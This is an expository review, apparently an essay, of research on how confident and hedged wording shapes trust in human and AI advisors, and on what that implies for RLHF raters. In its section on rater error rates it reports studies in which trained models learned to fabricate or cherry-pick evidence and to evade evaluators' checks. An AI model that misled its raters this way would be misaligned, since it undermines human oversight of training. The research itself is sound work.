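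Tenney and colleagues attribute the results to plausible deniability. A listener can't tell from a loud voice whether the speaker is 60% or 95% sure, or whether the confidence is about the task at all. Speakers can't see their own posture and expressions, so they can claim they didn't mean anything by them. Listeners can also repeat a speaker's exact words to others more easily than they can describe how the speaker acted.

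To test this, the researchers had both candidates respond to their poor scores by denying they had ever been confident. The 462 participants rated how credible the reaction was and how much they trusted each candidate, again from 1 to 6. The confident candidate averaged 3.63 if he had shown confidence only in his manner, but 2.33 if he had put it into words.

Another experiment removed the deniability for some participants. Participants watched videos of two candidates using a tablet, one nodding and moving smoothly, the other hesitating. Some believed the candidates were doing the practice round, and others believed they were rating products online. The confident manner hurt the candidate only when participants connected it with the task on which the candidate then did badly. This suggests that the penalty depends on whether listeners can tie the confidence to something they can check, which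 is usually easier when the confidence is expressed in words.

In these experiments, the two candidates had performed equally well, so participants lost nothing by choosing the one who seemed more confident. The results don't show that people would choose a more confident candidate over one with a better score.

### When a hedge should pay

When readers can't tell whether an AI answer is right, the calibration view and the confidence heuristic both predict that they will prefer the one that sounds surer. When readers can see that an answer is wrong, the calibration view predicts that they will prefer a version with a hedge to one with a strengthener. The hedge penalty would therefore become a bonus for answers that a rater recognises as wrong and remain a penalty for all others.

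Pozzi and Mazzarella's ratings give a rough idea of when hedging would pay overall. Before participants learned the truth, the confident witness was ahead by an average of 0.49 points across the two groups. The confident witness was ahead by 0.69 points if both witnesses turned out to be right, and behind by 1.43 if both turned out to be wrong. If *p* is the probability that a claim is right and *q* is the probability that the listener finds out whether it is, then:

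average gain from sounding confident = (1 − *q*) × 0.49 + *q* × (0.69*p* − 1.43(1 − *p*))

If listeners always find out whether a claim was right, sounding confident works better than hedging only for claims that are more than about 67% likely to be right. For a claim with a 50% chance of being right, hedging works better only if listeners find out more than 57% of the time. For a claim with a 30% chance, that threshold falls to 38%. For a claim with an 80% chance, sounding confident works better however often they find out.

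The exact thresholds come from one courtroom story and would differ elsewhere. But the calculation shows that hedging does better than confidence only when a claim is fairly likely to be wrong and listeners learn the truth often enough. A rater who never checks an answer is in the same position as participants who had read only the witnesses' accounts. For that rater *q* is 0, and a confident answer does better even if it is almost certainly wrong.

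The witness experiments didn't include a plain answer either. Readers can check "It's 170 km", but if it's wrong, they can't fault the chatbot for saying it was certain. If fluent, detailed prose works like a confident manner, a plain answer might get much of the benefit of sounding sure with less of the punishment for being wrong. Training a model on the judgments of raters who catch some of its errors would then discourage strengtheners, but not necessarily encourage hedges.

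## The view that people dislike unsure advisors, not uncertain advice

The cautious witnesses in Tenney's experiments admitted that they were unsure. An advisor can also attribute uncertainty to the event, as a weather forecaster does by giving a 70% chance of rain. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons argue that people dislike advisors who seem unsure of themselves but do not dislike uncertain advice itself. Their paper *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast events such as sports results, stock prices and the weather.

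### Separating the advisor from the advice

In the first six studies, people recruited online predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. They believed that the advice on each game came from a different person. The researchers actually took it from betting markets with well-calibrated odds, so it was always good.

In all but one of these studies, the researchers varied the advisor's confidence and the certainty of the advice independently. Some advisors began with "I am not sure, but", while others just gave their prediction. The prediction could be certain ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game") or uncertain ("There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win"). An advisor could sound unsure while making a certain prediction, or give a probability without sounding unsure. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable,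 competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

The plain answer here is a certain prediction with no preface. The table shows participants' ratings of each wording, as quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's commentary on the paper, and in the Chicago Booth Review article.

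| Wording | Rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but …" | Much lower than without the preface |
| "I am very confident that …" | Higher than without such high confidence |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Higher than certain advice |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Higher than certain advice |
| "I am X% confident that …" | Same as certain advice |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points | No lower than certain advice |
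| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower than certain advice |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower than certain advice |

The confidence heuristic predicts the ranking in the first two rows but not in the rows on probabilities and ranges, where participants rated answers expressing uncertainty in these forms at least as highly as a plain answer.

Two of the wordings don't fit neatly into a division between unsure advisors and uncertain advice. Participants marked down "probably", which describes the game, but not "I am 57% confident", which describes the advisor's state of mind. Perhaps people want to know how likely the outcome is, which a percentage tells them and "I am not sure" does not. But that doesn't explain why participants marked down "probably", which is about as informative as "more likely". People may hear "probably" as a speaker backing away from a claim, and "more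 likely" as a claim in its own right.

### Choosing an advisor and following the advice

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice when they made their own predictions. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisors. When one gave certain advice and the other gave an approximate probability, 82.4% chose the advisor who gave the probability if that advisor came second, and 83.8% did if that advisor came first.

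A laboratory study found that people preferred uncertain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher. An advisor who gives a team a 90% chance should therefore gain more from stating the number than one who gives it a 55% chance.

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons later looked more closely at whether people act on uncertain advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants first made a prediction and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human advisor. At least half also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. For example, some participants read only that the model expected two football teams to score 45 points in total, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

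In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the ten sports studies, the interval typically made participants about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's prediction over their own. In a study of COVID-19 deaths, the interval raised the weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52.

Two results from the last study may help explain this. Participants estimated, for example, how many of 100 people preferred politics to sports or owned an iPad. They chose the advisor's answer 34.8% of the time when they saw only a best guess, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. They also thought the advisor's best guess was more accurate when it came with an interval, although the guess was the same.

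The second clue is that an interval can show people that their own estimate is implausible. When the participant's first answer fell outside the 75% interval, adding the interval raised the share choosing the advisor's answer from 37.1% to 44.8%. When it fell inside, the share changed little (25.4% without the interval and 23.4% with it). In the COVID-19 study, people whose first answer fell inside the interval gave the advice less weight if they saw the interval (0.37, compared with 0.43 without it), perhaps because it reassured them that their own answer was reasonable. The gain from adding an interval may be smaller for raters of AI answers, who usually have no first answer of their own.

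Intervals also made bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the human advisor's predictions were random, and participants would have done better to ignore them. Adding an interval still raised the share who followed the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%.

### When the question already has an answer

Baseball fans know that nobody can be sure who will win tonight, so an advisor who gives the Cubs a 57% chance doesn't seem ignorant. Gaertig and Simmons acknowledge that all the events in their 2023 studies were inherently uncertain.

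Many questions people ask a chatbot have a settled answer. If an advisor gives a 70% chance that the Suez Canal opened before 1870, the listener learns that the advisor doesn't know the date, even though the doubt is expressed as a probability.

Psychologists distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Ülkümen and colleagues (2016) found that people prefer words such as "chance" and "probability" for aleatory uncertainty, and words such as "sure" and "confident" for epistemic uncertainty. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) tested whether people also prefer advisers who match their words to the type of uncertainty.

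In Woo's first experiment, 30 people judged whether historic events happened before or after a given year, and another 30 judged whether a city's temperature on a future date would be above or below a given figure. Everyone received advice from two computer-generated advisers of similar accuracy. One used phrases such as "I am 80% confident that", and the other "There is an 80% chance that". Woo measured an adviser's influence as the difference between the change in participants' confidence when the adviser agreed with them and the change when it disagreed.

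| Task | Adviser's words | Competence (1 to 7) | Influence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historic dates | Confidence | 4.7 | 28.2 |
| Historic dates | Chance | 4.7 | 27.7 |
| Future temperatures | Confidence | 4.6 | 12.7 |
| Future temperatures | Chance | 4.4 | 12.1 |

Participants showed no preference for the fitting words in either task, but they could hardly tell the advisers apart. When asked which adviser had used each of six terms, they got 3.18 right on average, about what they would get by guessing. Woo then made the advisers easier to distinguish by using photographs of real faces and having each adviser appear several times in a row. Even so, the five experiments together provided only limited evidence that people noticed whether the wording fitted the question.

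If people don't notice the fit, an advisor can probably talk about "chance" on a factual question without seeming odd. But both advisors in Woo's first experiment stated a percentage, and neither gave a plain answer or said "I'm not sure". So the experiment can't show whether people rate a probability as highly as a plain answer when the advisor could have known the fact.

Research on how people react to scientific figures comes closer to answering that question. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 participants in the UK. In the first, everyone read that an estimated 8 in 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because there was too little data.

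Across the experiments, people trusted the figure less and relied on it less in decisions when they read that the evidence was poor or of uncertain quality. Giving a reason made no difference. Saying that the evidence was good did not increase trust, which suggests that people assume a figure rests on good evidence unless told otherwise.

The speaker expressed no personal doubt in these warnings, yet they still reduced trust, so an advisor can't avoid this effect merely by leaving out the word "I". Schneider and colleagues contrast these warnings with uncertainty about the number itself, such as a range around an estimate. Earlier research had generally found that this kind of uncertainty does not reduce trust.

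In *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, Løhre and Teigen (2023) had participants read about leaders who chose between two options after saying either "I am quite uncertain" or "It is quite uncertain" which was better. Other leaders said they were, or it was, quite certain. In the second study, with 632 participants, leaders who said "I am uncertain" received an average competence rating of 3.58 out of 7, and those who said "It is uncertain" received 4.10. Leaders who expressed certainty scored about 5.2 with either wording, so the impersonal wording removed only about a third of the penalty for expressing uncertainty.

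The first study found a larger advantage for the impersonal wording, and the third found no significant difference. In the fourth, 187 people compared the two wordings side by side. They considered the leader who said "It is uncertain" more competent, but the one who said "I am uncertain" more honest.

Plain statements of fact may also be harder to compete with than plain predictions. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, asked people to imagine two men in a pub giving driving distances. One said a city was 50 miles away, and the other said he was certain another city was 50 miles away. Most people (58%) thought the man who gave the plain answer sounded more confident. Across nine studies, people often found plain statements more credible than statements with "certain" in them. Adding "I am certain" may suggest that someone disagrees, or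 that the figure comes from judgment rather than measurement.

### One belief in several wordings

Suppose an advisor's best guess is that two cities are 170 km apart, and the possible distances form a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 19 km. The advisor then thinks there is a 70% chance that the cities are more than 160 km apart, and also a 70% chance that the distance is between 150 and 190 km. The table shows how people would rate different ways of expressing this belief, compared with the plain answer "They're more than 160 km apart," if the findings on sports forecasts apply here.

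| Wording | What the listener learns | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but they're more than 160 km apart." | The advisor has some doubt | Lower |
| "There's a 70% chance that they're more than 160 km apart." | The exact probability | Higher |
| "There's a 70% chance that they're between 150 and 190 km apart." | How far off a guess might be | No lower |
| "They're more likely to be over 160 km apart than under." | The probability is above 50% | No lower |
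| "They're probably more than 160 km apart." | The probability is above 50% | Lower |

The percentage and the range are also the most useful wordings. A driver whose electric car has 160 km of charge left can decide whether a 70% risk of running out is worth taking, whereas "I'm not sure" could mean a risk of 55% or 90%.

The first prediction is the safest for a distance that anyone can look up. The percentage beat the plain answer for baseball games, but the evidence on plain statements makes that less likely here. A listener might wonder why the advisor didn't check a map. The range may do better, because people expect some error in an estimate of distance.

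### Which AI answers should lose marks

If raters respond to a language model in the same way, the hedge penalty should fall mainly on answers in which the model says it is unsure. "I'm not sure, but it's about 170 km" should score lower than "It's 170 km", while an answer with a best guess and a range should score about as well as the plain one. A model could then express its uncertainty without losing reward by changing its wording. Kim and colleagues (2024) directly tested first-person hedges in an AI's answers.

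This should work best for forecasts and numerical estimates. It will be harder when the question asks for a name or a single date, because the model can't give a range for the author of a book. It could give a probability or list the likeliest candidates, but either would show that it doesn't know. Telling users that the sources are weak or disagree could also lower their opinion of the model, even if that is true and useful.

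The instructions raters receive could matter too. Løhre and Teigen's results suggest that raters would prefer "It is uncertain" when scoring competence and "I am uncertain" when scoring honesty.

Even if raters reward ranges and probabilities, they may not reward accurate ones. Gaertig and Simmons's participants followed advice about equally whether it came with a 75% or a 95% interval, and adding an interval made even random predictions more persuasive. A model trained on such judgments could learn to add a range to its answers without learning how wide the range should be.

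## Whether people can find out that an advisor was wrong

When listeners don't know whether an advisor was right, the confidence heuristic and the calibration view both predict that they will favor the advisor who sounds surer. The two views make different predictions for when listeners find out. Sah and colleagues tested both predictions with one task by controlling who received feedback on the advisor's accuracy.

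### Guessing weights from photographs

In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound bands, then saw which band an advisor favoured and how sure the advisor was. The researchers told them that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph. They could then revise their answer, and they earned lottery tickets for accuracy.

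Each participant had one of four invented advisors. Two were 95% confident on average, and the other two 30%. In each pair, one advisor chose the right band for all of the first five photographs, and the other missed by two to four bands every time. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every advisor gave the right band without stating any confidence, and participants received no feedback. Participants then rated their advisor on six qualities, such as competence and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score.

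The second study had 377 participants and used only five photographs, all with stated confidence. One group received free feedback, one received none, and one could buy it. The table shows the credibility scores of participants who received free feedback in each study.

| Advisor | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and accurate | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and accurate | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and inaccurate | 2.84 | 2.98 |
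| Confident and inaccurate | 2.23 | 2.39 |

The confident, inaccurate advisor came last in both studies, as the calibration view predicts. An accurate advisor who sounded unsure did slightly worse than one who sounded confident in the first study, but there was no significant difference in the second.

In the first study, an advisor's accuracy affected their influence, but their confidence made no significant difference. Participants gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. They thought less of an inaccurate advisor who had been sure than of one who had been unsure, but followed both about equally. The researchers suggest that ratings capture what people consciously think of an advisor, while influence may also reflect reactions they aren't aware of. Even participants who had just watched an advisor miss five times in a row moved about halfway towards the advisor's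 next answer, perhaps because they thought the advisor had the better photograph.

In the second study, the results without feedback fit the confidence heuristic. Confident advisors received higher credibility scores than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20) and had much more influence (0.93 against 0.60), whether or not they were accurate.

Participants rated the confident, accurate advisor 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, so without feedback they didn't fully assume that the confidence was justified. But they gave that advisor's answers about the same weight in both conditions (0.89 and 0.84). Since people who rate AI answers give scores, the penalty for hedging may be smaller than the gap in influence suggests.

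Price and Stone's students did not turn against the overconfident financial advisor after getting feedback. Sah and colleagues point out that the two advisors in that study gave probabilities only about 15 percentage points apart, while the advisors in their own study differed by 65 points. Listeners may not penalize a modest exaggeration even when they see the outcomes.

### When checking has a price

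Participants in the third group could buy feedback on the next photograph for one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn per photograph. The feedback arrived after their final estimate, so it could only help them with later photographs. Of those with a confident advisor, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Over the five photographs, participants bought feedback an average of 0.63 times with a confident advisor and 1.58 times with an unsure one.

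In this group, confident advisors again had more influence (0.77 against 0.54). The difference came from participants who never bought feedback. They gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42, while buyers gave both about 0.68. But participants chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers may have been warier of confident advisors from the start.

If raters behave in the same way, hedging has a second disadvantage. It prompts raters to look the answer up, so they catch a larger share of the errors in hedged answers than in confident ones. The calibration view predicts that raters will penalize an error less if the answer was hedged, but that helps a model only if they also check the confident answers.

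### Judging an advisor by one's own knowledge

People without feedback may still know something about the question. Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, who ran the dot-box experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that people use this knowledge to judge advisors. If a judge and an advisor choose between two options and make independent errors, then:

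agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If their errors are independent, a judge who is right on 70% of two-option questions will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of them and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. Counting agreements therefore ranks the advisors correctly, but it shrinks the 20-point gap in their accuracy to 8 points.

A judge can do better by taking their own confidence into account. If the judge is 95% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor has only a 5% chance of being right. If the judge is 55% sure, the chance is 45%, so the disagreement is only weak evidence that the advisor is wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. It would explain why participants in the dot-box experiment were influenced more by the better advisors even without feedback.

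The heuristic fails when the advisor tends to make the same mistakes as the judge. In a second experiment with 46 people, advisors were right either 80% or 60% of the time and, separately, agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisors as more competent, and the advisors' accuracy had no significant effect on the ratings. Accuracy did affect how much the advisors influenced participants, though less than agreement did. Even participants who got feedback after every trial somewhat favoured advisors who agreed with them.

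In a third experiment, three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants favoured the advisor who tended to agree when participants were already confident. With feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the advisor who tended to agree when participants were unsure, and whose advice was therefore more informative. Some of these differences were small, and the first advisor's advantage over the second without feedback was not statistically significant.

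A rater who relies on the same strategy will catch an AI's errors only when the rater already knows the answer. If the rater firmly believes something false, an answer that repeats the mistake will look competent and a correct answer will look wrong.

### AI advisors with a bad record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps making errors. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. In most conditions, they then texted an advisor about five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

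The advisor in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some of them received only a bare hint, "The correct answer is", followed by one of the options. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer on the fifth question.

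| Experiment | Form of advice | Feedback | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3 | Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

People who got feedback relied much less on an AI that had been wrong, but without feedback the AI's record made no significant difference in either experiment. The percentages are lower in the third experiment because its fifth question was the one participants had answered correctly with the most confidence, while in the first two experiments it was one they had been very unsure about.

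In the third experiment, a hint, which is a plain answer with no reasons, changed far fewer minds than a conversation did (17% versus 42% overall). An AI may therefore persuade people much more by explaining its claims than by stating them plainly.

These results are compatible with Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people can learn something about their advisors without feedback, because Jones and colleagues deliberately made the agreement-in-confidence heuristic useless. For the first four conversations, they picked two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that the participant had confidently got wrong. An AI that was always right agreed with the first pair of answers and disagreed with the second, and an AI that was always wrong did the reverse, so both agreed with two confident answers and disagreed with two. The experiments show that people can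 fail to notice a terrible record, but they may do better outside the laboratory, where their confidence is usually a more reliable guide and they may have hundreds of conversations to learn from.

Participants' ratings again differed from their behaviour. In the second experiment, they thought the AI that was always right had made fewer errors (3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) than the one that was always wrong (4.0), yet they followed both equally. In the first, they rated the reliability of the AI that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7, but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. People who score answers may therefore notice more than their decisions suggest.

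The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants recruited online. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, their final answer matched the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. On the last question, 90% adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, which do not differ significantly.

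This result doesn't show that people trust an AI more because it is an AI. The human advisors often knew little about the questions, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. About half of the people with a human advisor mistook their advisor for an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest. The experiment also doesn't show how people treat human and AI advisors without feedback, since everyone received feedback.

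Jones and colleagues told their AI to persuade people of false answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes without such instructions. They also varied the advisor's accuracy but not how confident it sounded, so they didn't test whether a hedge would have protected it. Zhou and colleagues did vary an AI's wording, in a game with feedback.

People resisted the AI's false claims mainly when they already felt sure of the right answer. Across conversations in which they couldn't infer the answer from the AI's record, people who were 50% confident in their first answer were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. Among people who were 90% confident, the AI succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the truth.

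### How raters work

Whether raters resemble the groups with or without feedback depends on how much time they have, what they can look up and whether anyone tells them the right answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers differ strikingly in how they choose and instruct raters and how they check and combine the raters' judgments. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on raters' judgments.) *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that direct evidence on the conditions under which people rank answers for training is still limited.

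The projects that do publish figures give raters several minutes per comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes 29 professional raters with bachelor's degrees who each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes per set. They could use any tools to check facts.

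Other projects restrict the tools raters can use. The two companies that supplied raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, took steps to stop the raters from using language models. This keeps models' opinions out of data meant to record people's opinions, but it also removes a quick way for raters to check unfamiliar claims.

A rater who can check an answer may not check it. A rater with 12 minutes and a search engine is in much the same position as Sah and colleagues' third group, who could get feedback at a price. Checking takes time, and the rater may spend less of it on answers that sound confident.

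Raters can also learn about errors from each other or from the developers. Developers commonly check raters' judgments against each other or against "gold labels", which are answers the developers have chosen. In the Cheems project, two raters worked independently, had to reach 90% agreement and discussed their differences. If only one rater spotted an error, the other would probably hear about it, but if both believed the same confident wrong answer, they would agree and not discover the mistake. A gold label can reveal a mistake that both raters made, but they learn of it only if the developers tell them.

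Even regular feedback might help raters less than it helped participants in these experiments, who dealt with the same advisor several times. A rater who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't penalize the model for its past errors. The hedge penalty therefore depends mostly on whether the rater notices an error while judging the answer.

### How often raters notice errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people could tell when a model was wrong. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. For each question, the evaluators saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another ten evaluators, computer science or electronic engineering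 students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and were allowed to run it. Both groups earned more when they were right.

The researchers compared answers before and after training. For the reading task, they trained one model using a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and another using a general reward model built from users' choices between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often the evaluators misjudged an output.

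| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training the models raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. With the general reward model, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers to the reading questions before training and 70.2% afterwards. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write programs without the mistakes people usually look for. These results show how easily evaluators miss errors, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of confident wording, so we can't conclude that hedges would have changed the evaluators' judgments.

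A rough calculation separates what the evaluators knew from what they guessed. Suppose they find the truth a share *k* of the time and otherwise toss a coin. They will then be wrong (1 − *k*)/2 of the time, so:

*k* = 1 − 2 × error rate

Before training, this gives 14% and 18% for the two groups of reading judgments and 37% for programming. After training, it gives 4% for reading with the general reward model and 9% for programming. With the other reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

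These shares can serve as the chance that a listener finds out the truth in the calculation based on Pozzi and Mazzarella's witnesses. In that calculation, sounding sure always worked better than hedging if listeners found out less than about 26% of the time. The reading evaluators' share was below that threshold even before training. The programmers' share was above it, at 37%, but at that rate hedging would work better only for claims with less than a 30% chance of being right. Thresholds from a courtroom story won't apply exactly to chatbots, but most of the evaluators' results are far from the conditions in which hedging would work better.

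The evaluators had three minutes, too little time for most people to read a whole passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Current models make fewer errors on questions like these, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

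More time to check advice would help, but it may not be enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 2022 research in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### Expert raters

Raters who know the subject should find errors more easily, because they can recognise them without looking anything up, but the evidence for this is thin. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programmers made fewer mistakes than the readers, but they had a different task, more time and the chance to run the code. After training, they were still wrong on nearly half of the programs.

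In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", though, and real experts might well have been harder to persuade.

Some projects recruit specialists. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal professionals judged work in their own field by comparing pieces and by scoring them against criteria. Some took part through their law firms' pro bono work, while a data company paid others, typically $100 to $150 an hour. At those rates, a seven-minute comparison would cost about $12 to $17, and checking a legal argument properly could take much longer.

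Several careful readers can often settle a question that one hurried reader gets wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers. The researchers consider judgments of that quality too expensive for large-scale training.

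## Whether people hear an AI's hedges as they hear a person's

People who can't check an answer may still react to its wording. Most of the evidence comes from studies of human advisors, but several researchers have varied how sure an AI sounds.

### Relying on an answer or looking it up

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran a test in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. They showed 25 people in the United States 106 questions about capital cities that few people know. Each question came with the opening words of a reply from an invented AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's…". Participants said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later, without seeing which city Marvin named.

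They relied on Marvin 89% of the time after a strengthener such as "I'm certain", 86% after a plain opening such as "The answer is", and 9.5% after a hedge. A plain answer therefore sounded almost as sure as one with a strengthener.

The effect of the hedge is probably larger here than in ordinary use, because participants had no other basis for judging the answer and nothing discouraged them from looking it up. Sah and colleagues' judges who got no feedback gave unsure human advisors far more weight, but they couldn't look anything up, so the contrast doesn't show that people discount an AI's hedges more than a person's. Testing that would require giving people the same hedged answer from an AI and from a person, which none of the experiments in this section did.

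### What people learn from a miscalibrated AI

Zhou and colleagues then turned the task into a 50-round game with three versions, each played by 25 new participants. Participants now saw Marvin's full answer, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", and got feedback after each decision. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half of the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin, or never did, would finish with zero.

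In the calibrated game, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. Participants made the right decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of the hedged ones.

In the other two games, Marvin was miscalibrated at first and calibrated for the last 30 rounds. In the overconfident game, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but came with a strengthener. In the underconfident game, five of the first 20 were right but came with a hedge. The table shows how often participants made the right decision.

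| Game | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident at first | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident at first | 66% | 98% |

The researchers say that participants in the overconfident game relied on Marvin too much at first, because they relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners when only 66% of those were right. But the scoring made relying the better choice whenever an answer had more than a 50% chance of being right. It would have been sensible for a player who couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones to rely on all of them, for an average gain of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points per answer.

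In the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording had become completely reliable, participants who had met an underconfident Marvin recovered almost completely, but those who had met an overconfident one still made the wrong decision 14% of the time. Zhou and colleagues note that Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry when an AI stated its confidence as a number.

This fits Pozzi and Mazzarella's finding that people punish overconfidence but not underconfidence. The scoring may also have contributed, since an overconfident answer could make a player lose a point, while an underconfident one could only keep them from earning one. The samples were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried but never learned.

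### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that an AI could avoid much of the penalty for hedging by not referring to itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and others with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but".

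First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. The hedges also made participants answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The direction of these results supports the view that wording determines a hedge's effect, but they don't establish it, because one wording can have a significant effect and the other a non-significant one without the difference between the two being significant. The results also suggest a drawback to using an impersonal hedge. If it reduces trust in the AI less because people pay less attention to it, it will also protect them less from a wrong answer.

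Zhou and colleagues' first experiment allows a rough comparison across many more phrases. The table shows how often participants relied on Marvin after some of these phrases.

| Opening words | Relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is not clear, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It's more likely it's" | 48% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
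| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

Each of the 25 participants accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. "It's very likely" even scored lower (56%) than "It is likely". The impersonal "It is not clear" scored almost as low as "I'm not sure", perhaps because "maybe" followed both.

"Probable" did worse than "more likely", as "probably" did in Gaertig and Simmons's sports studies. But people in those studies rated "more likely" no lower than a plain prediction, whereas in this experiment it cut reliance from 86% to 48%. This may be because a question about a capital city has a settled answer, unlike a question about tonight's score. The researchers left out phrases that were mainly numerical, so the experiment can't show whether a percentage would have done better.

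### The same hedge in another language

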